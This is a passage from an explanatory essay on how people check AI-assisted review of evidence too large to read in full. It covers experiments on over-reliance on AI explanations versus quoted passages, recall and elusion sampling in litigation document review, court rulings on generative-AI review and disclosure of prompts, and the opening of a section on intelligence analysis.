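| Amounts match the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
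| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | no defects | no defects |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | no defects | no defects |

The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant for the first three requirements. In all three, a reviewer has to find particular facts scattered over many pages.

About nine tenths of the reduction in errors came from fewer false alarms, in which students objected to paperwork that was in order. Students working alone made about 165 errors, of which 22 were missed defects and the rest were false alarms. Students with the assistant made about 90 errors, of which 14 were missed defects and the rest were false alarms.

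Detection did not improve for proof of ownership, where both groups found three of six defects, and was slightly worse for the debtor's address. Two other requirements had no defects. Worledge and colleagues warn that the numbers are small, and several students sometimes reviewed the same defective case. The software also marked a requirement as satisfied if a student ran out of time, which may have increased the number of missed defects, especially in the slower group.

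Unlike the students, who already object too often, the court's staff object too rarely. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although the researchers found defects in six that should have prevented judgment. The trial with students therefore can't show how much the assistant would help the staff.

Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but that those using it accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. The researchers consider this over-reliance small but present across the requirements.

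On average, the students were right about 94 percent of the time and the assistant alone about 93 percent, a difference that may be due to chance. These figures imply that the assistant made about 104 wrong recommendations and the students made about 90 errors. If the students caught most of the wrong recommendations, they accepted fewer than 52, so at least 38 or so of their 90 errors must have come from overruling a correct one. The students therefore introduced nearly as many errors as they corrected.

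Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. For the five requirements with any defects, two annotators agreed on 88 to 97 percent of cases, although using a majority vote of three annotators should have removed some of their mistakes. The trial is still good evidence that trained people can work faster with quotations selected by an AI without accepting everything it recommends, but weaker evidence that they find more of the defects that matter.

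### Passages, explanations and summaries

The assistant in the court trial offered quotations and an explanation together, so the trial can't separate their effects. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared passages with explanations. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly taken from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation written by an AI.

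| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (implied) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (implied) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and people in all three groups were about equally confident. The last two rows are calculated from the overall figures, assuming exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. By that calculation, people with explanations accepted about three in five wrong answers, compared with one in four for people with the full article. Irons and colleagues also found directly that the explanation group was significantly worse at detecting errors.

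This didn't show in overall accuracy because most answers were right, and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those. If 10 percent of the answers had been wrong, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, the explanation group would have been the most accurate, at 92 percent, compared with 89 percent for the group with the full article and 84 percent for the group with passages. A company could then truthfully say that explanations made its reviewers faster and more accurate, even though the reviewers accepted most of the AI's wrong answers. If half of the answers had been wrong, the explanation group's accuracy would have fallen to 69 percent, while the other two groups would have scored about 82 percent.

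The experiment tested an unfavourable kind of explanation, because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore thought they were reading a review when they were usually reading an argument for the answer, although the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped more, but a reader who sees only the finished explanation can't tell what instructions the model received.

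The explanations reduced accuracy the most when an answer combined several facts, such as a list of threats to an animal. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. A memo that accuses a supplier of fraud is much more like an answer that combines several facts. But the participants were members of the public, and professional reviewers with something at stake might read explanations more critically.

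Summaries have had mixed results. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues had 206 law students work with legal complaints. Some received AI summaries, and others received complaints in which an AI had highlighted important text. Highlighting reduced the time they needed by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, according to a review by Worledge and colleagues. Highlighting probably helped more because it leaves text in its original context, while a careful reader has to check a summary against the complaint.

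A more recent trial at the University of Minnesota shows that AI can help people understand legal sources. About 100 law students took part, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start of a legal assignment, and the other used it only for final editing. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that the early users produced better work more quickly and also did better at later stages when neither group had AI.

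Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, had expected a different result. In a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), he attributed the result to the AI helping students understand the source materials. The trial measured the quality of students' legal analysis and didn't test whether they could spot an error deliberately placed in an AI's summary, so it doesn't contradict the work on over-reliance.

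### When nobody knows which marks are right

Showing people what an AI has found can also change how many problems they report. Anoki generates video advertisements with AI and needs reviewers to catch scenes that show a product wrongly, such as trousers with an extra pocket. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) describe a review of 120 advertisements. An AI flagged possible errors, and five employees accepted or rejected each one and added any others they noticed. Two reviewers later checked 60 of these advertisements with the AI's findings hidden.

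In 58 percent of the scenes in those 60 advertisements, a majority of the reviewers who saw the findings marked the product wrong. Reviewers who didn't see the findings marked it wrong in 26 percent of scenes on average. One person reviewed the advertisements both ways, two weeks apart, and marked the product wrong in 57 percent of scenes with the findings and 19 percent without them.

The findings may have helped people notice real defects or persuaded them to mark scenes that were fine. Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell how much each effect contributed, because nobody had labelled these scenes independently of the AI. In 120 scenes from other advertisements that did have independent labels, the AI flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes, but also 30 of 91 sound ones.

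Those error rates can't settle which reviewers were right, because the AI's error rates may have been different in the main round, where it flagged 70 percent of scenes. If the rates were the same as on the labelled scenes, about 65 percent of the scenes were defective, and the reviewers who saw the AI's findings were closer to the truth. But if it wrongly flagged 60 percent of sound scenes, instead of 33 percent, only about a third of the scenes were defective, and the reviewers who didn't see the findings were closer. The labelled set also leaves out 26 scenes on which the labellers disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

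Other details of the study don't settle the question. Extra time alone didn't close the gap. Even the slower reviews without findings marked only 35 percent of scenes, while the majority with findings marked 65 percent on the same advertisements. The one person who reviewed both with and without findings also seemed to tire without them. Over three batches of 20 advertisements, this reviewer's rate without findings fell from 25 to 21 to 12 percent, and the median time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings, the rates for the same batches were 61, 50 and 59 percent. The AI may have kept the reviewer alert, or it may just have kept supplying findings that the reviewer could accept with one click.

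The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 cases in which the AI reported a mispronounced word. Anyone can listen to a word again and decide whether it was mispronounced, but judging whether a product has the right shape requires comparing a moving image with several catalogue photographs. People may rely less on an AI's judgment when they can easily check its findings themselves.

### Why the results differ

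The effort of checking explains much of the difference between these experiments. Finding the date of a debtor's last payment in 55 pages may take minutes, but comparing a quoted date with a recommendation takes seconds. The court assistant saved the most time on tasks like this. It saved no significant time on proof of ownership, where the student still had to follow a debt from one buyer to the next.

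It also matters whether checking requires a separate decision. The law students saw the quotation next to the recommendation, so they could compare the two without opening anything. The chatbot users had to stop reading and follow a link, and few did. If the director's memo put a short quotation under each of its twelve statements, she would probably check more of them than if it gave only file names.

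Training may have helped the law students catch errors, since they first practised on both acceptable and defective cases. It can't explain the gain in accuracy, because both groups received the training. Nobody has yet tested whether the benefit lasts. Each student used the assistant in a single session of a few hours, whereas a court employee would see thousands of recommendations, most of them right, and might stop reading the quotations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

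The most important difference is whether the material would look different if the answer were wrong. Suppose an AI states that researchers watched some birds with drones, when according to the article they used motion-triggered cameras. A passage about the cameras exposes the mistake. An explanation written to defend the answer may sound just as convincing when the answer is wrong, and a reference number looks the same whether or not the source supports the claim, so both can reassure a reader without giving any grounds for confidence.

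The reliability of a reviewer's approval can depend on what the reviewer read. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, about 9 percent of the answers that people accepted after reading passages were wrong, compared with 11 percent after reading the full article and 21 percent after reading explanations. These approvals would look identical in a company's records, so the manufacturer should record what the director was shown when she approved a suspension, as well as her approval.

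People who were shown passages also rejected about 16 percent of the right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them. Whether this error rate is acceptable depends on the decision. Wrongly rejecting a fraud finding might cost the manufacturer some money, but wrongly accepting one might ruin a supplier.

### Small files and large archives

To score people's decisions, researchers need to know the right answers, and they usually find them by having someone read all the evidence. This limits most experiments to material that a person could read. Annotators of the debt cases needed about 14 minutes per file. The articles about threatened animals were short enough for participants in one group to search in full. The advertisement study used evidence that people could easily watch, but it had no independent labels, so its main result could be interpreted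 in opposite ways.

Reviewers of a small file can also check for missing evidence themselves. When the court assistant reports that a file contains no proof of the debtor's address, a student who doubts it can look through the other pages. The director can't do that with two million documents. The trial's finding that people can catch many false recommendations about a file they can search therefore doesn't show that they would notice evidence missing from an archive too large to search.

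The people who saw only three passages were closer to her position, because they couldn't open the rest of the article. On answers that combined several facts, they did somewhat worse than people with the full text, though the difference could be due to chance. They also accepted fewer answers, and that caution might protect an innocent supplier. However, three passages are a far larger share of a news article than twelve documents are of an archive.

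Researchers could study something closer to the director's problem by building large archives in which they have planted the answer. In one version, the supplier would be guilty, and in another, credit notes under a different company name would clear it. Reviewers would see only what an AI selected, and the researchers could count how often the reviewers suspended the innocent firm. Experiments on debate between AI systems already do something similar on a small scale by hiding a text from a human judge. An artificial archive would still leave some doubt, because researchers can plant only the kinds of misleading evidence they have thought of.

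## How do courts deal with evidence that nobody can read in full?

Lawsuits between companies often depend on archives too large for any judge or lawyer to read in full, and courts were handling such archives long before language models existed. Suppose the manufacturer suspends the supplier and the supplier sues. In the United States, the case would go through *discovery*, where each side can demand documents from the other. The supplier asks for everything about its billing, deliveries and refunds. The manufacturer has to search its two million emails and payment records and hand over the relevant ones (lawyers call them responsive), except for confidential exchanges with its lawyers.

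The manufacturer is searching for documents that could make it lose the case, but the law doesn't require it to find everything. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the search has to be reasonable and proportionate to the case, and a lawyer certifies this by signing the response. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that this signature has never required anyone to read every document. Courts therefore need some way to tell a reasonable search from a poor one.

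### From keywords to trained software

Lawyers once relied on keyword searches and badly overestimated how much those searches found. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, David Blair and M. E. Maron (1985) studied a legal team searching about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit over an accident. The team believed it was finding at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron sampled the documents the searches had not retrieved and estimated that the team had found only about 20 percent. Close to 80 percent of the documents the lawyers did retrieve were relevant, so they could not tell from the results that they were missing so many. Some of the missed documents used the words "event" or "problem" instead of "accident".

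*Technology-assisted review*, or TAR, replaces the keywords with software that learns from people's decisions. In the version that ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes as the most widely used, reviewers mark some documents as relevant or not, and the software scores the rest by how likely they are to be relevant. The reviewers then check the highest-scoring documents, and the software uses their decisions to rescore what remains. They repeat this until few relevant documents turn up. Nobody reads the rest, which may be most of the archive.

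Maura Grossman, a lawyer and researcher, and Gordon Cormack made the best-known case for such methods in a 2011 article. They argued that these methods can be more effective and more efficient than exhaustive manual review. Their evidence came from searches of 569,034 emails, of which about one in 170 was relevant to a typical topic. According to Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, the results ranged from 67 percent precision with 87 percent recall to 88 percent precision with 69 percent recall.

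A year later, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, magistrate judge Andrew Peck became the first judge to approve TAR in a written opinion. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) quotes Peck's view that TAR "should be seriously considered for use in large-data-volume cases".

### What a sample of 1,500 documents can establish

Suppose the manufacturer's system keeps 100,000 of the two million documents, and 80,000 of those are relevant. To estimate how many relevant documents it missed, someone has to read a sample of the 1,900,000 it discarded. The share of relevant documents among the discards is the *elusion rate*. If a random sample of 1,500 discards contains 15 relevant documents, the estimated elusion rate is 1 percent, so the system missed about 19,000 relevant documents. Estimated recall is then 80,000 out of 99,000, or about 81 percent.

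Another random sample would probably contain a few more or a few fewer relevant documents, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from 0.56 to 1.65 percent. The system therefore missed between 10,600 and 31,300 documents, and its recall is between 72 and 88 percent. At 50 documents an hour, one person could read the sample in 30 hours. A sample four times as large, with the same elusion rate, would narrow the recall range to about 77 to 85 percent but take 120 hours. In practice, the recall range would be somewhat wider, because someone also has to estimate the figure of 80,000 by sampling the documents the system kept.

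When relevant documents are rare, the elusion rate can be low even when a search was poor. The AI that searched this archive for evidence of fraud found only 400 of the 1,000 documents relevant to the supplier's billing. The other 600 were among the almost two million documents it discarded, so the elusion rate was 0.03 percent. A random sample of 1,500 discarded documents would have a 64 percent chance of containing none of the 600, and the manufacturer could then truthfully say that its check had found no missed documents.

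If a sample of that size contains no relevant documents, we can be 95 percent confident that at most about 3,800 relevant documents remain among the discards. That limit means a recall (the share of all relevant documents found) of at least 95 percent for a search that has found 80,000 relevant documents, but recall could be below 10 percent for one that has found 400.

Sampling is almost useless for finding one decisive document. If the system discarded a single email that would clear the supplier, the sample has a 1 in 1,267 chance of including it. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that any valid audit has to read on the order of *N/m* discards to rule out *m* missed documents among *N* discards. A random sample would have to cover about 56,000 of the 1,900,000 discards to be 95 percent sure of including at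 least one of 100 missed documents, and 1,805,000 to be equally sure of including a single missed document.

They also prove that someone who reads only the documents a search kept, however many, cannot put a useful limit on what the search missed. The director's twelve documents are a small case of this. The guarantees hold only if the searcher fixes the search and the audit rule before looking at the audit's results. Someone who adjusts the search after seeing the sample needs a new sample.

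Recall also gives every document equal weight. A lawyer who reports 81 percent recall has not said whether the 19,000 missed documents are routine delivery notices or include every credit note from the sister company.

### A checker who doesn't know the software's answer

A reviewer who judges whether sampled documents are relevant can be biased by knowing where they came from. If she knows that all 1,500 documents are discards, she may expect them to be irrelevant and read them less carefully. Suppose she recognises only eight of the 15 relevant ones. The estimated number of missed documents then falls to about 10,000, and estimated recall rises from 81 to 89 percent, although the search is no better.

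Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that an estimate of recall is valid only if it uses independent judgments of relevance. Litigation often fails this condition because legal teams use the same review decisions to train the software, decide when to stop and measure success. Cormack and colleagues propose two ways of building blind judgments into the review itself and illustrate them with a lawsuit over the accounts of a failed insurance company. The manufacturer's simplest precaution would be to mix documents the system had discarded with ones it had kept and remove every sign of which was which.

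Lawyers disagree about whether to sample anything besides the discards. In an ordinary TAR review, people reject many of the documents that the software shows them, and some of those rejections are mistakes. A test that samples only the documents nobody reviewed will never find these mistakes. The ACEDS article gives an invented example with five million documents:

| What happened to the documents | Number | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
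|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked them relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked them irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody reviewed them | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Testing only the unreviewed documents means assuming that the reviewers' count of 250,000 relevant documents is correct. Adding the 80,000 they missed makes recall 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76 percent. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37 percent.

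The invented reviewers are very inaccurate, since 40 percent of the documents they reject are relevant. The article's author also works for an e-discovery company and advises plaintiffs, who usually benefit from stricter tests. But ACEDS cites measurements by Grossman, Cormack and three colleagues from a real review of 169,000 documents, and these show gaps almost as large. In one instance the elusion method put recall at 94 percent, while the fuller sample put it at 65 percent. In another, the figures were 91 and 55 percent.

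The proof that an audit has to sample the discards still holds, but the discards must include everything the other side won't receive, whether it was rejected by the software, a person, or an earlier keyword search. In an example from ACEDS, keywords find 50 percent of the relevant documents and TAR then finds 70 percent of those, so overall recall is 35 percent.

Some courts have accepted the argument. In 2018, Grossman, the court-appointed special master (a neutral specialist who assists the judge) in the *Broiler Chicken* price-fixing case, ordered samples from all three groups, of the sizes in the table. Judges in the *Uber* passenger assault cases and the *Insulin Pricing* litigation later rejected defendants' plans to sample only unreviewed documents. The *Insulin Pricing* judge was reluctant to impose one side's test on the other, but found that the defendant hadn't shown that its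 own test was reasonable.

### Generative AI against the older methods

With generative AI, a lawyer describes in ordinary language what counts as relevant, and a language model applies that description to each document. Relativity, which makes widely used review software, sells one such tool, aiR for Review. For each document, aiR gives a recommendation, the passages it relied on and a short explanation.

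In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of aiR with Relativity's older TAR tool. They used 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt, a choice Keeling describes in *Results Are In* as deliberately difficult. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. One lawyer spent 18 hours on the aiR review, while a team of 24 people spent 1,123 hours on the TAR review.

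An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without knowing the results, and marked 73 as relevant. The aiR review had found 64 of these, a recall of 88 percent (95 percent confidence interval 78 to 94). The team had found 47, or 64 percent (52 to 75). Precision was 29 percent for aiR and 39 percent for the team. At these rates, the aiR review would have led to handing over about 22 percent of the collection, and the team's review about 12 percent.

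The team had reported a recall of 100 percent after sampling only documents that the software had discarded and finding none relevant. But the software had passed about 71 of the expert's 73 documents to the reviewers, who rejected a third of them.

Cormack and Grossman obtained the data and argue that the headline figures compare two different tasks. With the older tool, a document had to pass both the software and a junior reviewer. With aiR, it had to pass only the software. When they applied the same rule to both tools, aiR's lead disappeared:

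| Who makes the final decision | Recall with the older tool | Recall with aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Junior reviewers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software alone | 97.2% | 88% |

Achieving the 97.2 percent would mean handing over all 34,409 documents that the older tool had queued for review, or three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman accept that this would probably cost too much to be reasonable. They have stronger evidence from a third program, which learned from the junior reviewers' decisions on a sample of 2,000 documents and then roughly matched aiR. At the team's pace, labelling 2,000 documents would take about 50 to 65 hours, far less than 1,123 but more than 18. aiR therefore still needs less labour, though it may not be cheaper. Relativity wouldn't tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges beyond a customer's basic allowance.

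Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cormack and Grossman developed the program that matched aiR. Relativity made both of the original tools and distributes the Redgrave study. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* calls the study independent while advertising a 98 percent cut in review hours. Cimplifi, another company in the industry, supported the study and describes itself as a "neutral participant" in its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). Redgrave shared its data with critics, who used it to find the mismatch, but it has kept the prompts confidential, so nobody else can repeat the aiR review.

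The choice of expert affects these results too. The expert rejected 61 percent of the documents that the junior reviewers marked as relevant. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by dividing the number of documents that both sides marked relevant by the number that at least one did. The expert and the junior reviewers scored 0.32, near the top of the range for professional reviewers in earlier studies (0.16 to 0.35). An archivist who judged the same documents twice scored only 0.60 to 0.81. A recall of 88 percent therefore means that aiR found 88 percent of what this expert considered relevant on one reading.

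Keeling and colleagues also showed the expert aiR's explanations and citations for 151 documents on which the two had disagreed or nearly disagreed. The expert changed ten from irrelevant to relevant and moved six more to borderline. Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* that, by the revised labels, the expert had originally missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents. But no second expert judged whether the explanations were right or only persuasive, and nobody tested whether they could also have led the expert to change a correct label. Wrong explanations could have persuaded the expert, since in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, AI explanations made people worse at detecting errors.

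### LinkedIn's search and the plaintiffs' questions

A court first ruled on a review of this kind in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case brought by subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service. LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 keyword searches and then let aiR decide which of 204,444 documents were relevant. People would check only samples of its decisions.

The plaintiffs asked the court to stop the keyword searches and have aiR read the complete files of all 19 employees whose documents were at issue. They also wanted LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the results. On 30 June 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and Beeler found that processing everything would cost too much for the case. The plaintiffs had also never argued that any of the 25 searches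 was too narrow.

The request for elusion figures failed because courts dislike "discovery on discovery", in which one side investigates how the other searched. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) quotes the order as requiring a "specific deficiency" in the documents handed over, rather than "mere speculation". The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents. An earlier order in the case required each side to disclose any use of technology-assisted review (TAR), and LinkedIn had done so.

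DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions about relevance. Peck, the judge in *Da Silva Moore*, now works at DLA Piper and co-wrote the analysis. "Accept" overstates the ruling, since the plaintiffs never objected to using aiR for those decisions, and the order doesn't bind other courts. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal had been more cautious in December 2025, when it welcomed AI that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks but doubted whether language models could handle the complexity of the case before it.

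There are good reasons for the rule Beeler applied. If every party could demand an audit of its opponent's search, rich parties could overwhelm poor ones with demands, and lawsuits would become disputes about software. A company also usually knows best how its own files are organised. But only LinkedIn can measure its elusion rate, because only LinkedIn has the documents its search discarded. Under this rule, the plaintiffs must show that something is missing before they can see the figures that would indicate how much.

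They do have other ways to look for gaps. ACEDS suggests using AI to check the documents they received for signs of missing material, such as months with suspiciously few emails, references to attachments that never arrived, and people who took part in discussions but whose files nobody searched. Comparing the documents with public filings or another company's records can also reveal omissions. The director could use some of these checks on the fraud memo. If one of the twelve documents mentions a credit note that isn't among them, she has found the specific kind of gap a court would want to see.

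Parties can also agree on rules for AI review before anyone starts searching. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reports that two sophisticated parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* agreed on a protocol that treats generative AI as a separate category of document review. By contrast, the order in *Schulte* was written for technology-assisted review (TAR) and required only that its use be disclosed.

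### When the summary is the proof

Every test described so far concerns a yes-or-no decision about whether a document is relevant. Cameron argues that such results are not evidence of the quality of the summaries, chronologies and narratives that lawyers produce with the same software. There is no answer key for a chronology. Cameron credits Maura Grossman with the related objection that citations show that the AI looked at the right document but not that it understood it.

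Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, adds that recall and precision apply to a fixed set of documents, so they can't be used for a generated text, which isn't a sample from anything. On this view, a reader can check a doubtful statement against its source but can find an omission only by redoing the work. This slightly overstates the problem, because questions written from the source can expose some omissions, as in *LongSumEval*. Still, a lawyer who can show that the search had high recall has no comparable measure for the memo.

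Rule 1006 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (text from CounselStack) lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of writings, recordings or photographs that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The underlying material must be admissible, but nobody has to introduce it at trial. The party offering the summary must make the originals or copies available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order that party to bring them to court.

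A summary under Rule 1006 is itself evidence, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2022) explained. Some courts had treated such summaries as only an aid to understanding other evidence, but an amendment that took effect in December 2024 settled the question. A new rule, Rule 107, covers illustrative aids, such as a diagram that helps a witness explain something. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *A Picture's Worth a Thousand Words* explains that these aids are not evidence and that jurors can't take them into their deliberations unless all parties agree or the judge finds good cause.

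Suppose the manufacturer offers a table, compiled by its AI, of 300 double charges in 30,000 deliveries. If the payment records are admissible and the supplier can inspect them, the table could be evidence even though no juror will see an invoice. The manufacturer would have to argue for the AI's conclusion that the supplier committed fraud, or call an expert, because that conclusion is an inference from the records and not part of their content. A summary also cannot bring in documents that the court would otherwise exclude, such as an email that repeats a rumour, even if the AI counts it along with 500 others.

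Access to the originals is the most important part of the rule, because it lets an opponent test the summary. The supplier would look for errors that the director has no reason to suspect, and it knows things she doesn't. For example, its accountants know that a sister company issued the refunds, so they would immediately search the payment records under that company's name.

The rule covers only the material summarised, though. If the manufacturer summarises twelve documents, the wording of the rule entitles the supplier to those twelve. The supplier can inspect all the payment records if the manufacturer uses a summary to show that they contain no refunds. A broad claim therefore opens more of the archive to inspection than a narrow one, which gives a careful lawyer a reason to claim little. The supplier has to rely on discovery and the manufacturer's search for everything else in the archive.

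Rule 106 deals with quotations taken out of context. When one side introduces all or part of a statement, the other can require it to introduce any other part, or any other statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". The text in Carolina Academic Press (2023) includes an amendment that lets the other side do this even if the added words would otherwise be inadmissible as hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. If the manufacturer quotes the auditor's note that half the March delivery never arrived, the supplier can insist that the jury hear at once that the auditor counted the stock and found all of it. However, the supplier must already know about the stock count, because Rule 106 relies on the party hurt by a quotation to notice what was left out.

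### Verified citations and missing prompts

Lawyers who file invented citations have pushed lawmakers towards stricter duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026), lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify what an AI produces and correct its errors, and must tell the court when they have used generative AI for a document they submit. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it, whether or not an AI supplied the citation. A law firm usually shares responsibility if one of its lawyers breaks this rule.

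The law doesn't define personal verification. A lawyer who had to read each cited source and compare it with the claim would catch the unsupported statements that were so common in the tests of research agents, but one who only had to confirm that the source exists would miss most of them. Even under the stricter interpretation, a lawyer could comply fully by verifying all twelve of the fraud memo's citations and still not learn of the refunds.

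A federal court in Connecticut has required disclosure of how an AI chose documents for an expert witness. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises*, an environmental group is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert witness is Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that Oreskes's research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the documents, and that she testified that she used "AI as a sieve". Shell asked for the prompts.

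In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to hand over any prompts and queries that Oreskes or her team had used to produce the report. Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November and added a second ground. Federal rules require an expert's report to disclose the basis for each opinion, and Oliver held that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reviews are part of that basis. The foundation has until 18 December 2026 to comply, but nobody kept a complete record. The foundation told Shell in 2025 that it hadn't stored its experimental prompts.

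Mayer Brown (2026) criticised the May order for treating prompts as part of an expert's method instead of comparing them to keyword searches or conversations with a research assistant. The firm thought the precedents for this were thin, and warned that parties might now demand every draft of every prompt, even for a tool that only narrowed down the documents. Meeting those demands could be expensive, but an expert who tries six prompts and keeps the list that suits her opinion has chosen her evidence in a way that her report won't reveal and a complete prompt history would.

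The prompts alone may not be enough to reconstruct the selection, because a language model can return a different list when given the same prompt again. The other side also needs the model's version and the lists it returned. Companies now have another reason to keep these records. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did.

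In both cases an AI decided which documents a person would see, but LinkedIn could keep its elusion figures to itself, while the foundation has to disclose its prompts. The cases differ in that LinkedIn was collecting documents for its opponents to interpret, whereas Oreskes was drawing conclusions and asking a court to believe them. The AI that wrote the fraud memo is much closer to Oreskes's position, because it selected the documents and offered an opinion based on them. By the reasoning in the Connecticut case, the director should be able to see the searches the AI ran as well as the documents it cites.

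### When nobody can afford to object

These protections work only if somebody uses them. The originals behind a Rule 1006 summary may go unread, and a judge won't usually add the missing context to a quotation that nobody has challenged. Shell first asked about the AI in 2025 and took more than a year to win its order, with lawyers arguing at each stage, which someone defending a small claim could not do. In the Los Angeles debt cases, where few defendants respond, the court had granted judgments despite defects that a defence lawyer would probably have raised.

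Requiring people to check AI output can make matters worse for those without lawyers. Williams, who studied New York's court rules, notes that where a judge adopts the state's model rule, people who represent themselves must, like lawyers, understand their AI tool's limitations and review its work carefully. Low-income Americans get too little help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems, so an AI may be the only help they have. Williams's broader complaint is that the courts prescribe training and careful review because they lack evidence about how often the tools fail. Telling people to be careful does little good if they don't know which mistakes to expect.

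AI could also help weaker parties. ACEDS expects it to let small legal teams examine an opponent's documents as thoroughly as only very large teams could before. But a party can examine only what its opponent hands over, and it would still need the money to go to court over what is missing.

A court could rely less on the parties by having a neutral person run the blind sample. The sampling in *Broiler Chicken* covered 3,000 documents, which would take one person about 60 hours to review at the director's pace. That expense is small for a national price-fixing case but unreasonable for a dispute over a credit card debt. The sample would also test only the search, not the summary.

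None of these rules applies when the director decides whether to suspend the supplier, because there is no lawsuit. The supplier may not learn of the memo until its orders stop. The director could still follow the most useful part of the procedure by sending the supplier the accusation and the twelve documents and giving it a week to reply. An honest supplier would reply with the credit notes. The week might also give a dishonest supplier time to destroy evidence or invent an excuse, but the manufacturer already has copies of the invoices and payments and can check any claimed refund against its bank statements.

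## How do intelligence agencies justify judgments drawn from too many reports to read?

An intelligence agency can't send a draft to the government it is spying on, as the manufacturer can send its accusation to the supplier, so it has to find its own mistakes. The policymakers who receive its conclusions see almost none of the reports behind them. In *ai and expertise*, an essay published by the CIA, Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't sit in on another country's cabinet meetings or inspect its missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret these things.

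In the United States, some officers collect information and write raw reports about what a source said or a satellite photographed. These reports usually conceal a source's name but describe how the source learned the information. Analysts search the reports, select those that matter and write an assessment. Their managers edit it, and analysts at other agencies may comment or disagree. A policymaker then gets a few pages, often from a briefer who can answer questions. The most formal product, a National Intelligence Estimate, gives the joint view of all the agencies and begins with a list of key judgments.

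Two 2015 directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, govern what analysts tell policymakers about the evidence. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, sets nine standards for analysis. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how analysts cite and describe sources.

### A mock judgment about rice

Here is a short assessment of an invented country, written to follow both directives:

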